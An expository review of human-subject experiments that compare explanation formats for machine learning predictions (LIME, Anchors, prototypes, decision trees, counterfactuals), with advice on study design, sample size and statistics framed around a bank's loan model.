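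Hase and Bansal gave every group the same 16 explained cases and let people read at their own pace. They also limited LIME explanations to five features, and those from a method based on typical cases to six importance scores. They acknowledge that they could have equalized reading time instead. Equal numbers of cases favor formats that give more information per case, while equal time favors formats that people can read quickly. I would fix the number of cases and record the time, because the bank will want to know how well its officers do and how long they take.

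The choice of which cases to explain can favor one format. LIME and Anchors each include a procedure for picking a few explanations that together cover as much of the model's behavior as possible. Hase and Bansal didn't use these procedures because the other methods they tested had no equivalent, and they note that LIME and Anchors might have done better in forward simulation with them.

The groups should also know the same facts about the prediction. An attribution for our applicant includes the score of −0.30, which shows that the case was fairly close, while a rule gives only the rejection. If the score helps, attributions will look better unless the other groups see it too. The same is true of the feature averages, which a reader needs to work out a weight from a contribution.

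Studies differ in whether participants can consult the explanation while they answer. In Hase and Bansal's forward test they couldn't, and some said they had trouble retaining what they had learned. Rawshan and colleagues tested people with and without the explanation on screen, and found that rules were harder to recall than to read. A loan officer who will always have the explanation on screen doesn't need to remember it, so a memory test could lead the bank to reject a format that would have worked.

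### Step 4: Choose the cases and the model's accuracy

If the bank picks test cases by hand, it can unintentionally pick ones that suit a particular format. Anchors, for example, gives short rules for clear cases and long ones near the decision boundary. Random selection avoids this. Hase and Bansal gave all participants the same test cases so that no group got easier ones, but this meant the study covered fewer cases overall.

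Edited cases need similar care. Hase and Bansal's software changed one to three features of a record to random values, and chose the edits so that the model kept its original prediction half the time. Random edits can produce combinations that rarely occur, such as a retired applicant aged 20. How well an officer predicts the model's output for that applicant may be a poor guide to how well they predict it for real applications.

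The share of wrong predictions in the test can determine which format scores higher. If half the predictions are wrong, people using format A in the earlier table would be right 65% of the time and people using format B 70%. If the model is right 85% of the time, those figures become 82.5% for format A and 77% for format B. The two formats tie when the model is right two-thirds of the time. Researchers who report only overall accuracy on a balanced test could therefore recommend the worse format for the bank. If they report scores separately for correct and wrong predictions, readers can recompute the result for their own model.

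That calculation assumes that people behave the same way whatever the mix, which they may not. A loan model with 85% accuracy makes three or four mistakes in 24 cases, too few to measure one person's overreliance well. Experimenters therefore add more mistakes, so participants see a lower accuracy than the model usually has. Cohen and colleagues told participants in their first experiment that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. For their later experiments, they selected problems on which it was right 60% of the time.

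Older evidence suggests that the model accuracy people experience matters more than the accuracy they are told. In the deception detection experiment in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), lowering the model's stated accuracy from 87% to 50% reduced people's trust and accuracy only a little. Even a stated accuracy of 50% produced more trust than no statement. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) tested classifiers with accuracies of 3%, 76% and 97%, and people trusted no version of a less accurate classifier more than any version of a more accurate one. The closest two classifiers are 21 points apart, so the experiment doesn't show how much a smaller mismatch matters, such as 76% versus 60%.

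The bank should tell participants the model's accuracy on the cases they will see, as well as its usual accuracy. Hase and Bansal also used a screening test to check that participants understood the balance of right and wrong predictions.

The order of the mistakes matters too, since an early mistake can put people off a model for the rest of the session. Buçinca and colleagues put the AI's mistakes at questions 4, 7, 11, 16, 22 and 23 for everyone, so each half of the session had three. They randomized which item appeared in each position.

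### Step 5: Recruit enough people

Suppose that people without explanations predict the model correctly 70% of the time, and the bank wants to be able to detect a rise to 75%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of answers in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250

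The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to 5% risk and 80% power. The middle term is the variance of the answers in the two groups. The gap is squared in the denominator, so detecting a rise half as large takes about four times as many answers.

The formula assumes that the answers are independent, but sixteen answers from one person are not, because some people are better at the task than others. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between people. If it is 0.1, the bank has to multiply the number of answers by 1 + (16 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.5. Each group then needs about 3,120 answers, or 195 people giving 16 answers each.

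Asking each person more questions reduces the number of people needed, but only to a point. With 32 questions each, the bank would still need about 160 people per group, and even with unlimited questions it would need about 125. Recruiting more people also won't help if a format happens to suit the 16 chosen cases. Hase and Bansal accounted for variation in both participants and cases by repeatedly resampling both at random to estimate the uncertainty in their results.

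Few experiments are this large. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites Caine's 2016 finding that the median user study at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, had 20 participants. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) reports that studies in that field averaged 34.5 participants, and that 21 of the purely quantitative ones had 16 or fewer. Hase and Bansal's 32 students completed 39 tests across ten combinations of method and dataset. For the income data, the margin of error on each method's gain was between ±8.6 and ±10.3 points, so a true gain of 5 points would usually have gone undetected.

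A sample can look adequate because the researchers assumed a large effect. For an experiment on credit decisions, *Explanation Navigator* (2026) calculated that 53 people per condition would be enough, assuming a conventional "medium" effect. Between two groups, that is a gap of half a standard deviation, or about 9 points if each person answers 16 questions and the intraclass correlation is the same.

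Small samples can also make formats look equally good. In a study by Cohen and colleagues with 20 people per condition, people recovered from the AI's errors on visual puzzles 16.2% of the time when they saw a written explanation and 37.5% when they saw the AI's probabilities. The differences between conditions narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055), but that is weak evidence that the formats are equivalent.

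#### Using the same people for several formats

The bank can cut its sample by showing each person two formats, because differences in ability between people then cancel out. If everyone answered 16 questions with each format, about 70 people in total would be enough to detect the same 5-point gap, assuming the gap is the same for everyone. With separate groups, the bank would need 390.

When participants see more than one format, they can carry over what they learned from one to the next. Someone who learned from counterfactuals that debt matters more than income still knows this when the attributions appear. Randomizing the order spreads this effect evenly across the formats but doesn't remove it. Using a different model for each format would remove most of it, provided that the experimenter also varies which format goes with which model.

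#### Correcting for several comparisons

Comparing four formats and a control group in pairs takes ten tests. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The tests share groups, so the true figure is somewhat lower but still far above 5%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, so each of the ten pairs needs a p-value of 0.005 or less. Holm's method, which Cohen and colleagues used, is less strict and protects just as well against false positives. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next smallest with 0.05/9, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

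With a Bonferroni correction, the bank would need about 330 people per group instead of 195 to keep 80% power for each of the ten pairs. If it decides in advance to compare each format only with the control group, there are four tests and it needs about 277. Earlier uncorrected results also need careful reading. Hase and Bansal tested each method at the uncorrected 5% level, and their one clear success on the income data, LIME, had a p-value of 0.014, above the 0.01 that a correction for five methods would have required.

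Researchers should also count each person once. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment on decisions, the 65 people who saw explanations were 74% accurate, and the 19 who saw only the AI's recommendation were 68% accurate (p = 0.02). The test had 2,014 degrees of freedom, which matches 84 people times 24 answers, minus 2, so it evidently treated each answer as independent. If answers from the same person had an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the test statistic would shrink by a factor of 3.3 and the difference would no longer be significant. Buçinca and colleagues repeated the experiment and reported the same main results, which is somewhat reassuring, but a repeat with the same kind of analysis has the same weakness.

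### Step 6: Measure the outcome itself

People's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to whether it helps them. In Cohen and colleagues' first experiment, explanations raised people's confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale but did not raise their accuracy. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people who rated an explanation highly predicted the model any better. Yet *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found that many researchers ask participants only whether an explanation seems explainable, or have them compare it with one that is obviously worse.

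Another shortcut is to replace the participants with language models. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tested 14 models in adaptations of five human experiments to see whether they ranked the explanations in the same order as people did. A model can be wrong about people's scores and still get the order right, as long as its errors for any two formats differ by less than the real gap between them, which leaves little room if that gap is 5 points. Kenny and colleagues do not expect this method to replace human testing. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites a replication in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects in earlier studies, but also gave significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. That is a serious defect for a bank that wants to avoid choosing a format that only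 appears to be better. A language model may also predict the output without using the explanation at all, a problem that *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) examines.

The hardest substitution to spot is a proxy task, in which people predict the AI's decision when the real aim is for them to make good decisions with its help. Buçinca and colleagues tested whether results from one task carry over to the other. In both of their online experiments, people saw 24 photographs of plates of food, and a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. The explanation was four photographs of similar plates for half of the plates, and a list of the ingredients the AI had recognized for the other half.

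In the proxy experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's decision. In the decision experiment, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 18 had no help, 19 saw only the AI's recommendation and 65 saw the recommendation with explanations.

| | Predicting the AI: similar plates | Predicting the AI: ingredients | Deciding with help: similar plates | Deciding with help: ingredients |
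|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share who preferred it | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |

On the proxy task, people were equally accurate with both explanations (64% overall) and preferred the similar plates. In the decision experiment, people preferred the ingredient lists and trusted them more, but they were better at overruling a wrong recommendation when they saw similar plates. The proxy task predicted neither which explanation people would prefer when making decisions nor which would help them catch errors. Even within the decision experiment, preference was a poor guide to performance.

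Buçinca and colleagues suspect that mental effort explains the reversal. People who have to predict the AI's answer must study the explanation, and they like the one that is easier to use, while people who have to judge the food can skip the explanation and go along with the AI. In a smaller study that fits this account, 11 people did the decision task while thinking aloud, which forces some attention to the explanation. Eight of them preferred the similar plates, as people had in the proxy experiment.

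I find the reversal in preference convincing because the differences are significant in both directions and the repeat experiments gave the same pattern. Similar plates helped people catch errors, but that advantage may not carry over to tabular predictions. The simulated AI made visible mistakes, such as taking churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and a photograph of fries beside the plate of churros makes that kind of mistake obvious. A loan model takes the debt ratio directly from the form, so it makes no such recognition errors for a row of similar applicants to reveal.

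Forward simulation is just a proxy when the person's job is something other than predicting the model's output. It is the right test for an auditor who has to predict how the bank's model will treat next year's applicants. For the loan officer, the bank should measure loan decisions.

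## Helping people predict the model with attributions, rules and examples

An auditor at the bank has explanations of this year's decisions and needs to know how the model will treat next year's applicants. Several experiments have put people in roughly this position and compared two or more explanation formats. Their results conflict on whether weights or rules work better. Much of the conflict comes from differences in the task, such as whether people could skip cases and whether they could see the explanation while answering.

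### Five formats on the same income records

Hase and Bansal covered the widest range of formats. Their tabular model was a small neural network that used census-style records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The LIME group saw five features with their weights, a baseline, the total and the predicted output. The Anchors group saw an if-then rule.

Hase and Bansal built the other formats themselves, including a path to the decision boundary. The software makes 10,000 random edits to a record, keeps those that flip the prediction, and picks the one that changes the fewest features. It then applies the changes one at a time, starting with the one that moves the score least, and displays the score after each step. A two-step path for our applicant could lower the debt ratio from 40 to 37, bringing the score to −0.15, and then raise income from 45 to 49, bringing the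 score to +0.01.

The prototype format needed a different network, which learns 20 typical cases, or prototypes, for each outcome. It measures how close a new record is to each prototype in its internal representation and predicts the outcome of the closest one. Readers saw the closest prototype and up to six scores for the features that made the record resemble it. This prototype determines the prediction, whereas the three neighbors in the loan example had no influence on the rejection. But using a different network meant that the groups weren't all studying the same model, and the prototype network was slightly less accurate (81.90% against 83.49%). A final group saw all four formats together, with only the last step of the path.

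Before seeing explanations, students correctly predicted the model's output 70.74% of the time on the income data. The table shows how much their accuracy changed after they saw explanations, and how highly they rated each format as an account of why the model made its prediction.

| Format | Answers | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% margin | p-value | Average rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
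| LIME | 179 | +11.25 | ±8.83 | 0.014 | 5.36 |
| Path to the decision boundary | 182 | +5.27 | ±10.08 | 0.271 | 4.61 |
| Anchors | 215 | +5.01 | ±8.58 | 0.234 | 4.99 |
| Prototypes | 192 | +1.68 | ±10.07 | 0.711 | 4.20 |
| All four combined | 254 | +0.33 | ±10.30 | 0.952 | 5.10 |

Only LIME's gain is significant at the 5% level, and it is no longer significant after correcting for five methods. The gap between formats is even less certain, since LIME beat Anchors by 6.24 points with a combined margin of error of roughly ±12 points.

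The 39 tests were spread over ten conditions, about four in each, so a single able student could have supplied a quarter of the LIME group's answers. Resampling four people reveals little about how much students in general differ, so the true margins of error are probably wider than those in the table.

Another reason for caution is that students given the combined format also saw LIME's weights, yet improved by only 0.33 points. Either the additional material hindered them, or some of LIME's gain was due to chance.

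These figures pool forward and counterfactual simulation. Hase and Bansal also report the two tests separately, but those results combine the income records with movie reviews, so it is unclear how much of LIME's 11 points came from forward simulation. Across both datasets, prototypes raised accuracy by 9.53 points on counterfactual simulation (p = 0.032) and lowered it by 2.64 points on forward simulation. Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may help only when people see them next to the case they are judging. The explanation stayed in view during the counterfactual test, but students had to remember 16 explanations for the forward test.

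The prototype result is also not significant after correcting for testing five formats. Hase and Bansal found two significant results among the 20 tests in the two breakdowns, and chance alone would produce one on average.

Students gave the combined format the second-highest rating on the income records, although it helped them least. Hase and Bansal also checked whether students who rated an explanation highly then predicted the edited case correctly. On the income records, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change of between −2.6 and +5.3 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer. That range allows for a modest relationship, but the bank couldn't choose a format by asking its auditors which one they found most enlightening.

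### When people can skip cases

Ribeiro and colleagues favored rules in the Anchors paper. They tested 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The students looked at ten predictions without explanations, then predicted the model's output on ten random new cases. They did this again with ten new cases after seeing one explanation, and again after seeing two. Each student used LIME for one dataset and Anchors for the other. One dataset was the income data that Hase and Bansal also used, and the other concerned whether released prisoners were rearrested.

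The students were told to answer only if they were very confident, and otherwise to choose "I don't know". The accuracy figures exclude the "I don't know" responses. The "with guessing" columns below, calculated from the published figures, show the score each group would have reached by tossing a coin for each case it skipped.

| | Income: answered | Income: correct when answered | Income: with guessing | Rearrest: answered | Rearrest: correct when answered | Rearrest: with guessing |
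|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 79.6% | 54.8% | 54% | 63.5% | 83.1% | 71% |
| One LIME explanation | 89.2% | 68.3% | 66% | 55.4% | 98.1% | 77% |
| One rule | 43.1% | 100.0% | 72% | 24.6% | 97.8% | 62% |
| Two LIME explanations | 78.5% | 89.9% | 81% | 63.1% | 72.9% | 64% |
| Two rules | 62.3% | 87.4% | 73% | 45.4% | 95.8% | 71% |

Students with rules were nearly always right when they answered, but they answered far fewer cases. If skipped cases are scored as coin tosses, each format leads in two comparisons. On the rearrest data, students with two rules do no better than students with no explanation. This scoring somewhat understates how much rules help, because people usually know something about the cases they skip, and the students with rules skipped the most.

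Letting people skip predictions suits Anchors because a rule makes clear when it applies. LIME's weights are only valid near the case they explain, and the explanation doesn't show how near. Ribeiro and colleagues consider this the main advantage of rules, and for some purposes it is. An auditor who can look up the model's decision whenever a rule doesn't apply loses little by skipping, but one who has to forecast every decision needs a measure that counts every case.

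Choosing cases at random can also make Anchors look better, because many of them will be clear-cut. Rules are broadest for clear-cut cases, and the model is usually right on them, so people who fall back on common sense tend to match its predictions. Hase and Bansal instead chose cases so that the model was wrong on half of them. Cases the model gets wrong tend to lie closer to the decision boundary, where rules are narrow and common sense is a poor guide to the model's predictions.

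The students may also have seen unusually good rules. In a simulation, Ribeiro and colleagues found that an average rule for their income models covered between 7.6% and 10.7% of new cases, yet students answered 43.1% of the income cases after seeing one rule. Some may have gone beyond the rule and relied on the ten predictions they had already seen. But much broader rules exist for this dataset. In their 2016 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues reported that two rules chosen for maximum coverage applied to 65% of the income cases. They described such datasets as well suited to their method because the model behaves simply over much of the data.

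#### How far a LIME explanation stretches

The 2018 simulation also tested a user who applied LIME too widely, using one explanation for every new case. This user was right between 65.7% and 81.0% of the time, depending on the dataset and the model. A user who applied rules was right at least 93.4% of the time.

Ribeiro and colleagues then simulated a more careful LIME user, who answered only when LIME's formula gave a probability above some threshold. They tuned the threshold on the test data until this user was as accurate as the one with rules. On income records, the careful LIME user could answer 17% to 22% of cases, about twice as many as the rules covered. On Lending Club loans, the rules covered more than twice as many cases as LIME. This difference between datasets may partly explain why LIME came out ahead in Hase and Bansal's tabular tests, which used only the income records. Real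 people couldn't match this simulated user, though, because the right threshold ranged from 67% to 91% and finding it required the test answers.

Rules were also quicker to use. After one explanation on the income data, students took 13.0 seconds per prediction with a rule and 28.5 seconds with LIME. Some of the difference may come from skipped predictions, which take little thought, but LIME's users also had to do arithmetic. Of the 26 students, 21 preferred the rules.

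### Rules or past cases for insulin advice

Few experiments have compared rules with examples of similar past cases. *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) did so with a system that advises people with type 1 diabetes on their insulin dose. The researchers recruited healthy people with no experience of the disease and asked them to imagine being patients, because real patients would have brought their own habits and biases to the task. One group saw rules, one saw examples, and a control group saw the advice with no explanation. The first experiment measured understanding, including whether people could predict the advice in new situations, and the second measured whether people followed the advice and made good decisions.

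Both formats contrasted the advice with an alternative. In the researchers' illustration, the rule is that the system advises a lower dose because the temperature is below 10 degrees, and would have advised a normal dose if it were above 30. The example-based version compares today's 8 degrees with yesterday, when it was 7 degrees and a lower dose proved correct, and a day two months ago, when it was 31 degrees and a normal dose proved correct. Unlike an Anchors rule, this kind of rule includes a change that would alter the advice, as a counterfactual does, and does not guarantee that the advice will stay the same when other factors vary.

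van der Waa and colleagues expected rules to teach people more because a rule states the cutoffs, while a reader of two examples has to work out where between them the advice changes. The results bore this out only in part. According to *Evaluating XAI*, people who saw rules were better at naming the factor that had decided the advice. But neither rules nor examples enabled people to predict the advice in new situations. Overall, the benefit of rules for understanding was small.

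The researchers attribute this to both formats describing a single decision and omitting the reasoning behind it. In their illustration, neither the rule nor the pair of examples settles which dose the system will advise at 20 degrees, and neither covers a day when a second factor also changes. A person could remember every explanation perfectly and still be unable to predict the dose. The careful reader of the loan model's rule had the same problem when the applicant's income rose to 60.

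This suggests that past cases may not be a good way to teach people to predict a model, but the experiment tested only pairs of examples. People might see more of the pattern in sixteen or fifty cases.

### Rules and weights for a whole model

LIME and Anchors explain single predictions, so people have to generalize from the few they have seen. Rawshan and colleagues avoided this by explaining the whole model at once. They trained a neural network on each of two datasets, one about wine quality and one about mushroom edibility, each with six features. They then fitted a simple decision tree ("Rules") and a simple linear formula ("Weights") to imitate each network. Their findings therefore apply more directly to an auditor who receives one summary of the bank's model than to one who receives many LIME or Anchors explanations.

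They first watched 24 undergraduates think aloud. The loan model shows what the students did. With the averages multiplied out, its formula is:

score = 0.04 × income − 0.05 × debt ratio + 0.10 × years in job − 0.60 × late payments − 0.40

Some students who saw weights did rough arithmetic. For our applicant, they would get about +1.8 for income, −2.0 for debt, +0.3 for years and −0.4 for the constant, and conclude that the total is a little below zero. Others ignored the size of the weights and looked at each weight's sign and at a bar showing whether the value was high or low. They would reason that income is fairly low and debt is fairly high, so the bank probably rejects the applicant. Students who saw a tree started at the top and compared one feature at a time with its cutoff until they reached an outcome.

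The students also had to change one feature, by as little as possible, to flip the prediction. Some with weights divided the shortfall by a feature's weight, which for our applicant gives 0.30 / 0.05, or 6 points of debt. They tended to choose the feature with the largest weight, which would be a mistake here because that feature is late payments and the applicant has none to remove. Others estimated the change by feel. Students with a tree moved a feature just past the cutoff at the top or the bottom of their path. Some students with either format repeated an earlier change.

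#### The 340-person experiment

For the main study, Rawshan and colleagues recruited 340 people online and excluded 300 others who failed a basic comprehension check. The results therefore describe people who can already read a small tree or a table of weights, and the bank should not assume that everyone can. Each participant worked with rules, weights, or a random mix. They predicted the model's output on 40 cases, with feedback after each one, and then tried to flip the prediction on 40 more without feedback. The explanation was on screen for only some trials, and participants had to remember it for the rest.

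Rules worked much better on screen than from memory. People with the tree predicted 74.8% of wine cases correctly when they could see it and 63.9% when they couldn't. For mushrooms the figures were 78.7% and 63.9%. With weights, hiding the explanation made no significant difference. To use a tree from memory, people have to recall which feature comes next and its cutoff, and one student in the earlier study went wrong by recalling the cutoff from a different branch. Remembering weights can be as simple as knowing that alcohol counts in a wine's favor and vinegar taint counts against it.

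The most helpful format depended on the data as well as on whether people worked from memory. For wine, people recalling weights did better than those recalling rules (72.3% against 63.9%). For mushrooms, people looking at the tree did better than those looking at the weights (78.7% against 65.6%). The researchers point out that the mushroom model is less linear, so a weighted sum suits it less well, and that the mushroom tree was slightly smaller. The size of the explanation generally made no significant difference, whether the tree had two or three levels or the formula had three or six weights.

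It is harder to say how much either format helped, because every group got both explanations and feedback. People shown weights may have done equally well from memory because they had absorbed the weights, or because they had learned the pattern from the feedback and hardly used the weights. A group with feedback but no explanations would have distinguished these possibilities.

People trying to flip predictions on the wine data succeeded in 43.6% of attempts with weights and 26.8% with rules. On the mushroom data there was no significant difference. Part of the problem is that the cutoffs in the rules come from a tree that imitates the network. Suppose the tree puts the cutoff for our applicant's debt ratio at 34 when the network's cutoff is 33. Someone told to change as little as possible will lower the ratio to 33.9 and fail. People with rules did make smaller changes. The researchers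 had chosen cases so that the tree and the formula matched the network 90% of the time, but evidently their boundaries still differed from the network's.

#### A simulated reader

To find out why people did better with one format than another, Rawshan and colleagues built a simulated participant called CoXAM. Weights and cutoffs are easier for it to recall when it has used them often and recently. An item's strength in memory is the natural logarithm of a sum in which each past use adds 1 divided by the square root of the seconds since that use. A weight used 4 and 100 seconds ago has a strength of ln(0.5 + 0.1), or −0.51, while one used only 100 seconds ago has a strength of −2.30. The program subtracts points if the item doesn't match the one needed, adds random noise, and recalls the item only if the result exceeds the participant's threshold.

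For people who calculate with weights, a case is harder when its features conflict more. CoXAM measures this conflict by dividing the size of the total by the sum of the sizes of the contributions. In the loan example, this ratio is 0.30 / 1.50, or 0.20. If all four features had pointed to rejection, it would be 1. The simulated person is slower and less accurate when the ratio is low. A controller chooses among the strategies by subtracting a penalty for each second of effort from the chance of a correct answer. With a penalty of one percentage point per second, a strategy that takes two seconds longer has to be at least two points more accurate to be chosen.

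CoXAM's average accuracy in forward simulation was within about 1.8 points of people's, and the correlation across conditions was 0.91. The correlation was lower for flipping predictions, at 0.72. These figures slightly overstate the match because the researchers first tuned CoXAM's settings to each participant's answers. They do not measure how well CoXAM would predict a new group of people.

The simulation is still useful for generating possible explanations of the results. On the wine data, judging by signs and bars was 73.3% accurate, while rough arithmetic was 48.1% accurate, no better than guessing. On mushrooms, arithmetic was more accurate, at 62.7% versus 52.8%. When CoXAM could use either format, it usually followed the tree because tracing took 9.1 seconds and judging by weights took 11.1. It did so even on the wine data, where weights were slightly more accurate. If real people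 also give up some accuracy for speed, giving the bank's auditors both formats might help little.

### Training an algorithm in the reader's place

CoXAM imitates human limits, but *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) leaves them out to test whether an explanation contains the information a task requires. In its method, SimEvals, the researcher pairs examples of exactly what a participant would see, such as a loan application with its LIME weights, with the correct answers to the question. A machine learning model then trains on these examples, as participants would in a practice round, and its accuracy on new examples measures how useful the information is. Repeating this for each explanation format shows which formats are worth testing on people.

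For forward simulation, Chen and colleagues used the same income dataset as Hase and Bansal and compared the results with those students' scores.

| | Algorithm, 16 training examples | Algorithm, 1,000 training examples | Hase and Bansal's students |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 94.2% | 100% | 81.9% |
| Anchors | 89.2% | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| No explanation | 82.3% | 88.7% | 70.7% |

The order is the same in every column, which Chen and colleagues take as confirmation that the method works. But three conditions have only six possible orders, so a random guess would match this one a sixth of the time. The students' order is also uncertain because the margins around LIME and Anchors overlap heavily.

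A larger problem is that the algorithm saw the explanation of the case it had to predict, while Hase and Bansal's students did not in forward simulation. LIME's display includes its own estimate of the model's output, so the algorithm could learn to read the answer from it. When the algorithm received LIME's weights without the baseline, total and predicted output, its accuracy after 16 examples fell from 94.2% to 86.3%, below the figure for Anchors. With 1,000 examples it recovered to 96.3%. So much of LIME's early lead came from the additional numbers, which a designer could include or leave out.

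SimEvals is more convincing as a way to rule formats out. If a trained algorithm can't answer the question from an explanation, an auditor probably can't either. The algorithm's success is weaker evidence that an auditor would succeed, because the algorithm never misreads a sign or forgets a cutoff. Chen and colleagues say that the algorithm's accuracy is not a forecast of human accuracy and that small differences may not carry over to people. In their experiments on other tasks, including detecting faulty training data, large differences in the algorithm's accuracy did correspond to large differences in people's accuracy.

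### Choosing a format for prediction

The evidence is thin, so the bank should run a pilot with its own model before choosing a format. Which format to try first depends mainly on the shape of the model and on whether the auditor can consult the explanation.

Weights are the better choice if the model behaves roughly like a weighted sum and the auditor must predict every case or work from memory. They should come with the baseline and the total, since readers can't turn contributions into a prediction without them. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that LIME may also be preferable near the decision boundary, where an Anchors rule becomes long and covers almost no other cases, though readers may still apply the weights too widely.

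A small decision tree is the stronger candidate if the model depends on cutoffs or combinations of features and the auditor can keep the explanation on screen, provided someone checks how often the tree agrees with the model. For an auditor who can leave some cases open, Anchors rules are faster and safer than LIME. The bank should then choose rules that together cover many cases, instead of explaining cases picked at random. In Ribeiro and colleagues' simulation on the rearrest data, an average rule covered 4.8% of cases, while ten rules chosen to complement each other covered about half.

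The evidence that explanations help people predict a model is weakest for past cases. The best result is that prototypes helped people predict the model on edited cases, but the model was a network built to reason by prototypes, and the explanation stayed beside the case during the test. Until someone repeats that result on tabular data alone, a bank that wants its auditors to predict the model has little reason to show them similar applicants instead of feature weights or rules.

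## Helping people predict the model with counterfactuals

An applicant who asks why the bank rejected them usually wants to know why it didn't approve them. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) traces the popularity of counterfactual explanations to a review by Tim Miller, who argued that the explanations people give each other are contrastive. People explain why one thing happened instead of another, even when nobody mentions the other thing. A counterfactual such as "The bank would have approved you with a debt ratio of 34" has this form. A feature attribution instead compares the applicant with the average past applicant, which isn't the comparison they asked for.

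The psychologist Ruth Byrne argues that someone told the bank rejected them because their debt ratio was 40 pictures only the actual situation, while someone told that a ratio of 34 would have got them approved pictures both the actual situation and the alternative from the start. Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, cite an eye-tracking experiment in which listeners looked at pictures of both situations when they heard a counterfactual, but only at a picture of the facts when they heard a causal statement. A counterfactual should therefore give people more to reason with, though it also takes more effort to process.

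Psychological research doesn't show that counterfactuals help people predict a model. People mostly think up counterfactuals about their own lives, after something has gone wrong, and use them to plan. A student who thinks that more study would have brought better marks can plan to study more for the next exam. A rejected loan applicant is in a similar position, but an auditor has to work out from one person's counterfactual what the bank will decide about someone else. Few researchers have tested whether people can do this. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, of which only 21% included any test with people.

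### A drink-driving app

Warren and colleagues invented an app called SafeLimit that predicts whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. It applies a standard formula to five features: units of alcohol, body weight, drinking time, gender, and whether the person drank on a full or empty stomach. The 127 participants first guessed the app's answer in 40 cases, seeing the correct answer after each guess.

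Each group read something different beside the correct answer. For a man who had drunk 4 units, the counterfactual group read that he would have been under the limit with 3 units. The causal group read that he was over the limit because he drank 4 units. The control group read only that he was over the limit. Everyone then predicted the app's answers for 40 new cases, without feedback or explanations.

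| | Counterfactual | Causal | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41 | 43 | 43 |
| Correct predictions, both halves | 63.6% | 61.4% | 59.0% |
| Satisfaction (8 to 40) | 27.83 | 22.79 | 25.86 |
| Trust (8 to 40) | 26.15 | 20.21 | 23.12 |

The counterfactual group beat the control group by 4.6 points (p = 0.003), or about four more correct answers out of 80. Explanations appeared only after people had answered, so the gap reflects something they learned and remembered. It was about as large in the second half as in the first. The gain is still small, given that people would score about 50% by guessing.

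The causal group scored between the other two groups and did not differ significantly from either. This is weak evidence that causal and counterfactual explanations are equally good. Judging by the spread of scores within the groups, the true difference could be anywhere from 1.5 points in favor of causal explanations to 5.9 points in favor of counterfactuals.

The counterfactual group also received more information than the other groups. Participants who read that the man would have been under the limit with 3 units learned the app's answer for a second case. Over the 40 training cases, this group learned 80 of the app's answers, compared with 40 for the other groups. A control group that saw each altered case as an ordinary extra example would show whether the advantage comes from the "if" sentence or from the additional answers.

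People found counterfactuals more satisfying and trustworthy than causal explanations, but not significantly more so than a plain statement that the man was over the limit. The ratings therefore reflect dislike of causal explanations more than enthusiasm for counterfactuals. Warren and colleagues suggest that a causal explanation of a single case may disappoint people because it only repeats a value they can already see.

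#### Categories and quantities

Participants in all three groups predicted the app better when the question was about gender or stomach fullness than when it was about alcohol units, weight or drinking time. They also improved from the first half to the second only on gender and stomach fullness. Warren and colleagues conclude that people understand categorical features more easily than continuous ones, and point out that methods for generating counterfactuals don't account for this difference.

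The choice of cases may explain part of the result. Each question asked people to consider one feature, and Warren and colleagues picked cases where changing that feature would flip the app's answer. The same drinks raise a woman's blood alcohol more than a man's, so if changing a woman's gender flips the answer, she must have been over the limit, and a man in the same kind of question must have been under it. Likewise, an empty stomach should always have meant over the limit and a full one under it. Participants could learn both patterns from the feedback without understanding anything else about the app. Questions about weight had no such shortcut, because the weight at which the answer flips depends on how much the person drank.

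Warren and colleagues suggest instead that the number of possible values matters more than the type of feature. Their materials contained 60 different drinking times, 36 weights and two genders, and accuracy rose as the number of values fell. If they are right, an auditor might learn more from being told that the debt ratio would have to drop "from high to medium" than "from 40 to 34". The bank would have to test this itself, because the experiment didn't compare the same feature in exact and rounded form. The accuracy gap between categorical and numerical features was also about the same with and without explanations, so it gives no reason to prefer counterfactuals for categorical features.

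### Familiar and unfamiliar decisions

Celar and Byrne came closer to testing the wording alone. Their app judged either whether someone was over the alcohol limit, which most people know something about, or whether a chemical was safe, based on measures such as pH and occupational exposure limits. The counterfactuals did not include a cutoff. Participants might read that a chemical would have been unsafe with a longer exposure, or that Elliot would have been over the limit if he had drunk on an empty stomach. The causal versions had the same content with "because" in place of "if".

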